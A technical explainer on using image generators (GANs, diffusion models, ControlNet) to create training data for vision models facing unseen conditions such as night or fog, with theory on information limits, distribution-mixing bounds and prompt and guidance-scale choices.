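# Training Vision Models on Generated Images to Cover Unseen Deployment Conditions

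## Unseen deployment conditions and how image generators work

Computer vision models learn from labelled images and work best on images similar to those. But a company that photographed its street scenes on clear days still needs its model to work at night, and a hospital's model may have to handle images from a new scanner. Gathering and labelling new images for each change is slow, and some conditions are rare or dangerous to photograph. An image generator is a program that produces new pictures from random noise, a text description or an existing picture. Engineers may be able to use one to generate images of the missing conditions and train the vision model on them, though researchers disagree about how well such images can replace real ones.

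*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) measured how a model performs in conditions missing from its training data. It tested HRNet, a neural network for semantic segmentation (assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person). After training on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes from clear days, HRNet scored 80.4 out of 100 on other Cityscapes images but only 20.6 on ACDC's images of streets at night. It scored 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 44.8 in rain. When the researchers trained it on images from all four bad conditions, it reached 65.3 at night, so the task is still feasible in the dark. Darkness doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Cityscapes and ACDC images also come from different cities and cameras. Real changes in conditions usually involve several such differences at once.

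The source data are the labelled images available for training, here Cityscapes. The target conditions are those in which the model must work, here Swiss streets at night. The downstream model is the network that performs the actual task, as distinct from the generator.

Covariate shift is a change in what the inputs look like while the rule linking an input to its label stays the same. With x for the image and y for the label:

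$$p_{\text{source}}(x) \neq p_{\text{target}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)$$

Weather and lighting change the pixels of an object such as a kerb without changing what it is, and how the pixels change depends on the condition. *LiDSeg* (2026), a paper on segmentation in bad weather, reports that fog, rain and snow alter an image's channels largely together, with a correlation above 0.8 between them. At night the correlation falls to about 0.5, because low light comes with sensor noise and patchy artificial lighting. Simply darkening a daytime photo therefore imitates night poorly.

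The definition is also slightly oversimplified. Some regions of night images are too dark for anyone to tell what they show. The ACDC annotators labelled many of these by consulting the original video and a daytime photo of the same place. For those pixels, the night image alone doesn't determine the label, so more varied training data can't fully solve the problem.

### How much of the target may the developer use?

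Studies differ widely in how much access the developer has to the target conditions. In domain generalization, the developer has source data but no target images. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled target images, such as footage from driving at night. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026), for example, uses Cityscapes as the labelled source and ACDC as the unlabelled target. A third setting gives the developer even more access, with labels for a few target images.

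Sakaridis and colleagues compared all of these on one older network, DeepLabv2. Trained on Cityscapes alone, it scored 38.0 across ACDC's four conditions. They then tried eight methods that use unlabelled ACDC images. Six scored below 38.0, and the best scored 45.7. The network scored 47.1 when trained on 100 labelled ACDC images, 49.3 on 200, and 55.3 on all 1,600. Methods for unlabelled images have improved a great deal since then. *LiDSeg* lists one at 73.8, close to the 75.0 that HRNet reaches with full labels, but the two networks differ, so the gap between these scores does not show the effect of labels alone.

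Deployment conditions are strictly unseen only if the developer uses no images from them, labelled or unlabelled, to train the model or to choose settings by comparing scores. The developer may still know in words what to expect, such as night or fog.

Many current downstream models start from networks that other groups have already trained on enormous image collections, which the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes as a change of paradigm. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) builds on two of these networks, CLIP and DINOv2. With Cityscapes as its only labelled data, the method scores 57.9 on ACDC's night images and 83.7 on fog. Cityscapes contains no night scenes, but the collections used to train CLIP and DINOv2 very probably do. "Unseen" therefore means absent from the source data, but not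 necessarily from the data used to pretrain the downstream model or to train the image generator.

### How a generator produces an image

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training set. Training pulls the two in opposite directions:

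$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Each update of D raises this quantity by increasing D's output on real images and decreasing it on generated ones. Each update of G lowers it by making images that get a higher output from D. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between one update of D and one of G. G never receives a real image. It learns only through its interaction with D, as the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes. In theory, the process ends when G's images have exactly the same distribution as the training images, and D can do no better than output one half for every image. In practice, G can collapse to producing a small range of images, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to supply variety.

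In theory, a fully successful GAN reproduces the distribution of its training set, so a GAN trained on daytime streets generates more daytime streets. It can generate night scenes only if its training set includes them. The generator's training images are its upstream data, and they matter at least as much as its design.

Most recent work uses diffusion models instead. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that these can produce high-quality images. The idea is to destroy real images with noise in small steps and train a network to undo the damage. The noisy version of an image x₀ at step t is a weighted mix of the image and random noise ε:

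$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The weight on the image shrinks as t grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and on their schedule the image's weight is about 0.28 at the halfway point and 0.006 at the end, by which time nothing recognisable remains. Training repeats a simple exercise:

1. Draw a real image, a random step t and some random noise.
2. Mix them with the formula above.
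3. Have the network predict the noise from the mixture and the step number, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts a portion of it and adds back a small amount of fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

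Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, z is the fresh noise (left out at the last step), and the constants α_t and σ_t set how much noise each step removes and adds back. The final image resembles the training collection as a whole but matches no particular image in it.

All those steps take a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that making 50,000 images with a strong diffusion model of the time took about five days on one high-end graphics processor. To reduce this, they introduced latent diffusion, which first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, known as the latent, and the decoder turns the grid back into an image. The noising and denoising happen entirely on the latent, and the decoder runs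 once at the end. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this type, turns a 512×512 image into a 64×64 latent (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2023), so each cell of the grid represents a patch of 8×8 pixels. The compression aims to discard only details that people would not notice, but a distant pedestrian or traffic light may be hardly larger than one patch.

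A separate network, the text encoder, turns the text prompt into a set of vectors, which the denoising network uses through cross-attention to make the image follow the prompt. Cross-attention computes how well each position in the image matches each text vector, then gives that position a weighted average of the text information, with closer matches weighted more heavily. The training images have captions, so the network learns which visual features go with "night" or "snow". Stable Diffusion's training images come from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. A developer whose own photos all show clear days can therefore generate a snowy street, because other people photographed snowy streets and put the photos online.

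### Steering the result

A prompt alone often has too weak a pull on the picture. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly dropped the condition from some examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time the program computes both predictions at every step and moves past the plain prompted one:

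$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(\text{no prompt}) + w\,[\varepsilon(\text{prompt}) - \varepsilon(\text{no prompt})]$$

The number w is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the model generates from the prompt in the ordinary way, and above 1 images follow the prompt more closely but vary less (*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, 2026). Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give 1 to 7.5 as the typical range in *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing*.

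Papers define the guidance scale differently, so their values are not always directly comparable. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, so ordinary prompted generation is at 0 on their scale instead of 1. *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation* (Alimisis, Mademlis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition. A guidance scale of 2 in such a paper equals 3 in the formula above. The difference matters for training data, where low values are often the interesting ones.

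Images generated from text alone lack boxes and pixel labels, which is a drawback for training. Several techniques instead start from a real, labelled image and try to keep its label valid.

One way to edit an existing picture is to add some noise to it and then denoise the result. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) does this, and the amount of noise sets the edit strength, from 0 (the original comes back unchanged) to 1 (the original has no influence). On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the original image has a weight of 0.63 at a strength of 0.3, enough to preserve the layout, but only 0.16 at a strength of 0.6. Meng and colleagues found that more noise gives more realistic but less faithful pictures, and that strengths of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for turning rough paintings into photos. That finding doesn't establish whether the same range suits street scenes, where the pixel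 labels must still fit the edited image.

Inpainting regenerates the part of an image under a mask and leaves the rest unchanged. A developer can use it to replace the forest behind an animal or add an obstacle to a road. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) surveys the use of inpainting on medical images.

ControlNet, the method of Zhang and colleagues, supplements the prompt with a spatial plan, which can be an edge drawing, a depth map (the distance to each point) or a segmentation map. It freezes the original diffusion model and attaches a trainable copy of the model's encoding half, which takes the plan as an extra input. The connections between the copy and the original start with all weights at zero, so the copy has no effect at first. Its influence then grows during training without damaging the original model's abilities. Fewer than 50,000 example pairs can be enough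 for this training.

*Diffusion Models for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) takes depth maps from easy scenes and uses text to generate difficult versions of the same scenes, so that the known depths can serve as labels for the new images. Photography cannot supply such pairs because, as *LiDSeg* observes, nobody can record the same moving traffic at the same instant in both clear weather and fog. ACDC uses GPS to match day and night images of the same place, but the cars and pedestrians in them are different. A generated pair is only as good as its label fidelity, which is whether the new image still matches its label.

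### Test sets and measures

Papers in this field often use the same few test sets. Two of these build on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Contents | What changes between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | About 10,000 images, 7 classes | Style: photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch; three for training, the fourth for testing |
| DomainNet | About 590,000 images, 345 classes | Style, in six varieties from photos to quick line drawings |
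| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions in place of photos |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Black-and-white sketches in place of photos |
| iWildCam | About 200,000 wildlife-camera images, 182 classes | Cameras at new locations |
| Waterbirds | About 11,800 images, 2 classes | How often each kind of bird appears on each background |
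| ACDC | 4,006 street images, 19 pixel classes | Fog, night, rain and snow in place of clear days |

Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photos of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can do well by looking at the background and ignoring the bird. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The background is a misleading cue because it predicts the label in the source data but not in the target conditions.

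The datasets also differ in how familiar their conditions are to a text-to-image generator. Cartoons and sketches are common on the web, and one word in a prompt is enough to generate them. The view from a particular wildlife camera, with its own angle, vegetation and infrared flash, is much harder to describe in a prompt. A method's good result on PACS is therefore weak evidence that it will work on iWildCam.

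The usual measure for classification is accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly. On Waterbirds, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it is lowest, because average accuracy can be high even when the model fails completely on waterbirds over land. For iWildCam, many researchers use macro F1, which scores each species on both missed animals and false alarms, then averages the scores with equal weight.

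Segmentation studies use intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the model correctly assigned to the class by the number that either the model or the annotator assigned to it:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

For each class, TP counts the pixels correctly given that label, FP counts the pixels wrongly given it, and FN counts the pixels of that class that were given another label. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes, and all the Cityscapes and ACDC figures above are mIoU scores. Riders count as much as road, although they cover far fewer pixels. An mIoU over all of ACDC is calculated after pooling the pixels from the four conditions, so it is not the average of the four separate scores.

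Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well an object detector draws boxes around objects. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than some threshold, often an IoU of 0.5. The boxes are ranked by the model's confidence, and precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) is plotted against recall (the share of true objects found so far) moving down the list. Average precision is the area under this curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Some benchmarks also average over several thresholds, which lowers the figure, so mAP values from different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

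### What a fair comparison includes

If a team adds generated night scenes to its source data and the model's score at night goes up, the increase alone shows little. A convincing study needs several comparisons.

Experiments with generated training images should at least include a real-only baseline, which is the same downstream model trained on the source data alone. The baseline should be trained for as many steps and tuned as carefully as the model that uses generated images. Otherwise, any gain may come from longer training or better tuning.

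The next method is conventional augmentation, which applies fixed image operations and takes very little compute. Alimisis and colleagues list rotation, flipping, cropping, blurring and colour changes, as well as newer methods such as CutMix, which pastes a region of one training image into another, and RandAugment, which applies a random selection of operations. A generator that only matches a well-tuned set of these operations does not justify the extra compute it needs.

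A text-to-image model can generate night streets because its training data contain images of them. Researchers could instead search those data for real photos of night streets and train the vision model on the photos directly. If this retrieval baseline works as well as training on generated images, the benefit came from access to a vast image collection rather than from generation. Studies omit this baseline more often than they should.

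Training on real target images gives an upper reference point for judging generated ones. On ACDC, DeepLabv2 scores 38.0 with no target images and 55.3 with 1,600 labelled ones, a gap of 17.3 points. With 100 labelled images it scores 47.1, which closes just over half of that gap. Annotating one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, so those 100 took about 330 hours. A generated training set that raised the same network's score from 38.0 to 47.1 would have replaced that much labour, and one that raised it to 40 would have replaced far less, however good its images looked.

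## What generated images can add to a training set

Generated images of streets at night draw on photos that other people took, so they may add nothing that those photos did not already contain. A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what they can add.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Let X be the facts about the world that matter for the task, such as how pedestrians look in the dark. Let U be the generator's upstream data and Z the images it produces. If the generator has no access to X except through U, then

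$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;U)$$

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. They write about language models, but the mathematics is the same for images. The information that U and Z jointly hold about X splits in two ways:

$$I(X;U,Z) = I(X;U) + I(X;Z \mid U) = I(X;Z) + I(X;U \mid Z)$$

The term I(X; Z | U) is the information the generated images add about the world once we have all the upstream data. We assume this is zero, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; U). Generating a million images instead of a thousand doesn't raise this limit. Neither does the random noise a diffusion model starts from, because the noise is unrelated to the world.

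Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, used the inequality to question a surprising result. A vision model trained with an earlier method, SynCLR, on images from Stable Diffusion had outperformed one trained on LAION-2B, the real images Stable Diffusion had learned from. The generated images can't have held more information than LAION-2B, but they showed the kinds of object the models were tested on, while LAION-2B covers a broad mix of subjects. When Geng and colleagues searched LAION-2B for real images of the right classes, models trained on these did as well as or better than models trained on the generated ones.

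### What the inequality leaves open

The limit is set by the upstream data, which may be vastly larger than the developer's own dataset. Write D for the source data and S for the generated images added to it. Li and colleagues split the total in the same way as before:

$$I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The last term is the new information. It is zero if the generator learned only from D, but almost certainly positive if D is Cityscapes and the generator learned from billions of web photos.

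Information can also come from outside the upstream data. A developer who knows that the cars will drive in fog can add that knowledge through the prompt, and a person who discards images with the wrong content adds knowledge too. Li and colleagues count any such outside check as a source of information, provided that it does not simply reproduce what the model has already learned.

A generator can also supply information in a more usable form. Night streets with cyclists are a tiny fraction of a web-scale collection, few come with usable labels, and a downstream model can train on only a limited number of images. A generator can produce ten thousand of them on request. Mutual information does not account for the work needed to find or use a fact. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the classical theory's assumption that whoever receives the data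 has unlimited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of a game alone. In the classical sense the program learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine what good play is. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, but they add that a high value does not guarantee better results on any particular new task.

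Training on mirrored copies of photos is standard practice because it improves accuracy, even though a mirrored photo contains nothing that the original lacks.

Geng and colleagues mention two further ways generated images could help. First, sometimes only the company that built a generator can obtain its upstream data, so everyone else can access the data only through the generator. Second, a generator can combine things that never appeared together upstream, such as a particular kind of roadworks and heavy snow. The inequality still applies to such an image, which is in effect a guess that snow settles on these roadworks as it does on other objects. But the guess may be correct, and useful to a model that would not have generalized that way on its own.

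### How mixing changes the bound on error

Information in this sense says little about error rates, so a second line of theory works with distributions of labelled images. Call the source distribution P and the generator's distribution G. With a generated images for every real one, the training set is a sample from the mixture

$$P_a = \frac{1}{1+a}\,P + \frac{a}{1+a}\,G$$

The total variation distance d(P, G) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any fixed classifier, "the classifier gets this image wrong" is one such event, so its error rates on P and on G can differ by at most d(P, G). Since only a share a/(1+a) of the mixture is generated, the error rates R on real images and on the mixture satisfy

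$$|R_P(f) - R_{P_a}(f)| \le \frac{a}{1+a}\, d(P,G)$$

Images with wrong labels also increase d(P, G), because the distributions cover images and labels together.

This bound can only get worse as a grows. It assumes, though, that the model will face more images from P. Let Q be the distribution in the target conditions. For any event, the gap between Q and the mixture is a weighted average of its gap to P and its gap to G, and therefore

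$$d(Q,P_a) \le \frac{d(Q,P) + a\,d(Q,G)}{1+a}$$

The right-hand side is less than d(Q, P) whenever the generated images are closer to the target than the source images are, even if the generated images are far from the source.

Suppose that d(Q, P) = 0.4, d(Q, G) = 0.2 and d(P, G) = 0.3. Adding one generated image per real one lowers the bound for the target conditions (night) from 0.4 to (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3 and raises the bound for the source conditions (day) from 0 to 0.3/2 = 0.15. With three generated images per real one, the bounds are 0.25 for night and 0.225 for day. With only generated images, they are 0.2 and 0.3. A larger share of generated images therefore improves the guarantee at night but weakens it by day.

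These are only upper bounds, and the actual error could be lower. A classifier with 5% error on the one-to-one mixture could have up to 35% error in the target conditions, compared with a bound of 45% from the source data alone. The two bounds also apply to different classifiers, because the training sets differ. The distances in the example are invented. Nobody can compute total variation for real photographs, and for day and night streets it is probably close to 1, since few photos could plausibly be either. Total variation also counts differences that don't affect the downstream model. If a generator left the same faint pixel pattern in all its images and no real image had it, d(P, G) would be 1, even if the pattern were irrelevant to the task.

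### When the generator has only the source data

The bound so far shows how generated images can hurt, but not how having more images can help. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) addresses this by bounding the gap between a classifier's error on its training set and its error on new images from P, for a generator that learned from the same training set. The proof relies on the training method being stable, meaning that swapping one training example barely changes the resulting classifier's loss on any image. The bound has a term proportional to d(P, G), which more generated images can't remove, and further terms that shrink as the training set grows.

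Generated images therefore make the bound shrink faster only if the generator approaches P quickly enough as the number m of real images increases. The theory does not guarantee this for a GAN. The bound shrinks like 1/√m without generated images, but only like (log m / m)^(1/4) with GAN images. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.17 at 10,000 real images. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GAN images are worth adding when the classifier has so few real images that it memorises them, but may do harm otherwise.

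The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. A ResNet-50 classifier reached 82.85% accuracy without augmentation. Adding images from StyleGAN2-ADA, a strong GAN, raised this to 92.29%, while random crops and flips raised it to 94.69% with almost no extra computation. Combining the GAN's images with crops and flips gave 95.04% at best, and 94.28% when a million images were added. Images from EDM, a diffusion model, did much better, reaching 97.74% when combined with crops and flips.

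Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, extended the bound and tested it more widely. Their version limits the excess risk, which is how far the classifier's error lies above the lowest error that any classifier of its type could achieve. For n real images, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the main terms are

$$\text{excess risk} \;\lesssim\; \frac{2a}{1+a}\,d(P,G) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+a)\,n}} + \dots$$

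The omitted terms cover stability, the generator's sensitivity to single training images, and the error on the training set. Going from no generated images to eight per real one cuts the second term to a third of its value but raises the factor in front of d(P, G) from 0 to 1.78. Kua and Song also point out that generated images can't improve a classifier by more than the excess risk of the baseline trained only on real images, so a classifier that is already near its best has little to gain.

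They trained four generators from scratch on each of six datasets: CIFAR-10, its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100, handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). One generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older design that makes blurry images. The others were a standard diffusion model, a variant called VP-SDE, and flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The four classifiers, also trained from scratch, were ResNet-18, ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2. Here are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent, with one added image per real one:

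| Classifier | Real-only baseline | With VAE images | With VP-SDE images | With conventional augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.66 | 72.62 | 75.85 | 76.85 |
| ViT | 58.69 | 58.97 | 63.07 | 61.29 |
| Swin-T | 58.66 | 58.63 | 64.47 | 61.41 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92 | 42.48 | 51.43 | 46.55 |

Weaker classifiers gained more accuracy from generated images. With eight VP-SDE images per real one, ConvNeXt-V2 rose to 66.41%, while ResNet-18 fell slightly to 76.25%. On MNIST, where every classifier already exceeded 99%, generated images usually lowered accuracy slightly. Results on skin lesions were mixed and did not fit the pattern of weaker classifiers gaining more. At the same eight-to-one ratio, VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18, the best classifier there, from 78.35% to 82.83%, while images from the standard diffusion model lowered ConvNeXt-V2 from 74.13% to 69.33%.

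To gauge the distance d(P, G), Kua and Song compared each classifier's error on real test images with its error on generated ones. The largest gap is an estimated lower bound on that distance. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.77 for the VAE and 0.03 for VP-SDE, and on five of the six datasets, generators with larger gaps tended to help less. Part of that relation may be an artefact, because some of the same test errors are used to calculate both the gap and the benefit.

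The bound fails to predict how much generated images help. CIFAR-10 left 45,000 images for training, so adding generated images can lower the second term by something on the order of 1/√45,000, or 0.005. Even the best generator's distance was larger, at least about 0.03. Judged by these two terms alone, adding generated images should have done more harm than good, yet ConvNeXt-V2 gained more than nine points on CIFAR-10. Kua and Song therefore use the bound to interpret trends, not to predict gains.

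Much of the gain came from longer training. Every classifier trained for a fixed number of passes over its data, so one with eight generated images per real one received nine times as many weight updates as the real-only baseline. The fair comparison is with conventional augmentation, for which Kua and Song added the same number of altered real images and trained for just as long. Conventional augmentation achieved most of the largest gains. With one added image per real one, it beat the best of the four generators in 9 of the 16 combinations of classifier and non-medical dataset, sometimes by only a few hundredths of a point. The generators kept a meaningful lead of 0.8 to 4.9 points with the three weaker classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On skin lesions, with eight added images per real one, conventional augmentation did best for three of the four classifiers.

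Having less real data made generated images more useful in one case and less useful in another. When Kua and Song kept only a fifth of CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2's gain from VP-SDE images grew from about 4 points to 10. On CIFAR-100, the same cut reduced the gain from 9.5 points to 2.4. The generator also had to learn from the smaller set, and the estimated distance between its images and the real ones rose from 0.08 to 0.31.

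The two studies got different results with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues raised its accuracy from 94.40% to 96.15% by adding two EDM images per real one, on top of crops and flips, whereas none of Kua and Song's generators improved on their 94.85% baseline at that ratio. The most likely reason is generator quality, since Kua and Song acknowledge that their diffusion model was well short of a carefully tuned one. In both studies the test images came from the same distribution as the source data, so neither measured performance under new conditions. They do show that generated images can raise accuracy without outside photos, which fits Finzi and colleagues' argument about computation.

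### How much weight to give generated images

In ordinary mixed training, the number of generated images also determines their influence. With nine generated images for every real one, the generated images get 90% of the weight in training. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) studies what happens when number and influence are set separately. Surrogate data are any cheaper substitute for real data, whether generated or collected elsewhere. The surrogate set as a whole gets a weight w and the real set gets 1 − w, regardless of how many examples each contains.

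Their simplest model is the estimation of an average. There are n real and m surrogate measurements, each a list of d numbers with random noise of variance 1, and the squared distance between the true averages of the two sources is B. Pooling everything with equal weight gives an expected squared error of

$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 B + \frac{d}{n+m}$$

More surrogate data reduce the second term, which comes from noise, and increase the first, which comes from the mismatch. Take n = 100, d = 100 and B = 2. Real data alone give an error of 1. Adding 900 surrogate measurements raises it to 1.72. With the best weight, the error becomes

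$$\frac{B + d/m}{B + d/m + d/n}\cdot\frac{d}{n}$$

which is 0.68 here, at a weight of about 0.32. The same 900 measurements do harm at a weight of 0.9 and good at 0.32.

The fraction in that formula is always below 1, so optimally weighted surrogate data help however poor they are, though a large B makes the benefit tiny. Jain and colleagues identify this as a form of Stein's paradox, the statistical result that pulling an estimate of three or more averages slightly towards an arbitrary point reduces the expected total error. The surrogate data restrain overfitting even when they have little to do with the task. Jain and colleagues also tried the method on real images, with CIFAR-10 as the real data and CIFAR-100 as the surrogate. The two share no images or classes, yet a formula based on how error falls with more data from each dataset alone gave good predictions of the results of mixing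 them.

All of this assumes that the n real examples come from the distribution on which the model will be tested. Jain and colleagues choose the weight by measuring error on held-out examples from that distribution. This method works for a developer with a few labelled night images, but not for one with only daytime images, whose real data are themselves a surrogate for the target conditions. No mixture is then guaranteed to help, and tuning the weight on held-out daytime images could even be misleading. In the earlier example with distances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the guarantee for the source conditions is best with no generated images, although adding them improves the guarantee for the target.

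## Prompts, guidance strength and filtering

How close generated images come to the target conditions depends partly on the developer, who chooses what the prompts ask for, how strictly the generator follows them and which images to throw away. These choices are easiest to see in a dataset made from text alone. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the lifting machine. Suppose a developer wants training images of the bird:

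1. **Class name.** The developer starts from the label "crane", which could mean either class.
2. **Prompt.** The developer turns the name into one or more prompts. "A photo of a crane" is still ambiguous, while "a photo of a crane, a wading bird" is not.
3. **Sampling.** The generator starts from fresh random noise for each image, so one prompt yields many different pictures. With the ambiguous prompt, some may show birds and others building sites.
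4. **Filtering.** A program scores the images and discards the worst. Whether it catches the machines depends on what it compares the images with.
5. **Label.** Every remaining image gets the label of the bird class, because the developer wrote the prompt for that class. Nobody looks at the picture, so any machine that got through now has a wrong label.

If a developer prompts a generator with only the word "crane" for both the bird class and the machine class, each label gets the same mix of birds and machines, and no classifier can learn the difference from those images. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation*, give "jaguar" (animal or car) as another example. They add that a generator may not have learned specialist names, such as those of many species in the wildlife dataset iNaturalist.

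### What to write in the prompt

The largest comparison of prompts comes from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. They generated 54 versions of ImageNet, varying the prompts, the guidance scale and the generator. Each version had 1.3 million images, about as many as the real ImageNet. They trained a ViT-B classifier only on the generated images in each version, then measured its accuracy on real ImageNet photos.

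They also measured how recognizable and how diverse the images were, using 50 per class from each version. For recognizability, they ran a classifier already trained on real ImageNet photos and computed its F1 score for each class, which drops when images of the class look like something else or when images of other classes look like it. For diversity, they measured how widely the same classifier's internal features spread within each class. They averaged both measures over the 1,000 classes.

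The table gives results for Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2, with made-up examples for the crane.

| Prompt type | Example | Recognizability | Diversity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name | crane | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.82 |
| Name and dictionary definition | crane, large long-necked wading bird | 0.615 | 0.696 | 45.05 |
| Name and broader categories | crane, wading bird, bird | 0.569 | 0.713 | 45.19 |
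| 80 fixed templates | a photo of the large crane | 0.510 | 0.790 | 49.88 |
| Language-model sentences | a crane with trees in the distance | 0.315 | 0.850 | 38.42 |
| Name and caption of a real image | crane, a bird standing in a field | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.04 |

Captions performed best, by more than five points. A captioning model wrote them from ImageNet's training photos, so the method isn't strictly text-only. It copies the settings in which people photographed each object, which helps when the test photos come from the same collection.

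Adding a definition to the class name would clear up an ambiguous one like "crane", but adding definitions to all classes hardly made the images more recognizable, made them more alike and lowered accuracy. It may be better to define only the ambiguous names.

The language-model sentences gave the most varied but least recognisable images. They came from T5, a 2020 model, and newer language models write more sensible scenes. Zhao and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for one short sentence about a photo of each class, followed by a few words on the background. Their example for "crane" describes the bird standing by a lake with mountains behind it. The model picked this meaning itself, so a developer who wanted the machine would have received a whole class of wrong images. Giving the language model a definition along with the class name should prevent this.

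The ranking changes when the test images differ from ImageNet. Here are Fan and colleagues' accuracies with one million training images, in percent. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photos collected to resemble those in ImageNet.

| Training images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photos | 66.7 | 40.3 | 29.4 |
| Bare names, guidance 7.5 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 13.1 |
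| Bare names, guidance 2 | 39.1 | 41.0 | 23.0 |
| Captions, guidance 2 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 19.5 |
| 80 templates, guidance 2 | 40.4 | 52.9 | 33.5 |

With the 80 templates, training only on synthetic images beat training on a million real photos by 12.6 points on ImageNet-R and 4.1 on ImageNet-Sketch, but it did far worse on new photos. The gains probably come from the template set, which was taken from the developers of CLIP and, besides photos, includes prompts for sketches, paintings, toys and embroidery. Those are the styles in these two test sets, so the prompts described the target conditions even though the classifier saw no real images of them.

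### Why the best guidance is lower than the default

In Fan and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion with caption prompts, raising the guidance scale made the images more recognisable but less varied, and above 2 it lowered accuracy:

| Guidance scale | Recognizability | Diversity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.800 | 54.66 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.04 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.675 | 51.13 |
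| 7.5 (default) | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.38 |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.621 | 33.59 |

Lowering guidance strength from the default of 7.5 to 2 raised accuracy by almost 15 points, even though the images became harder to recognise. The default suits someone who wants one good picture, but it produces images that look much the same, and a classifier trained on them learns only a narrow version of the class.

The best guidance strength depends on the prompts and the generator. With bare names it was 1.5, the lowest value Fan and colleagues tried for them, probably because only the random noise varies the images when the prompts are identical. Google's Imagen did best at 1.5 and Muse, another Google model, at 0.3, presumably on the scale that starts at 0.

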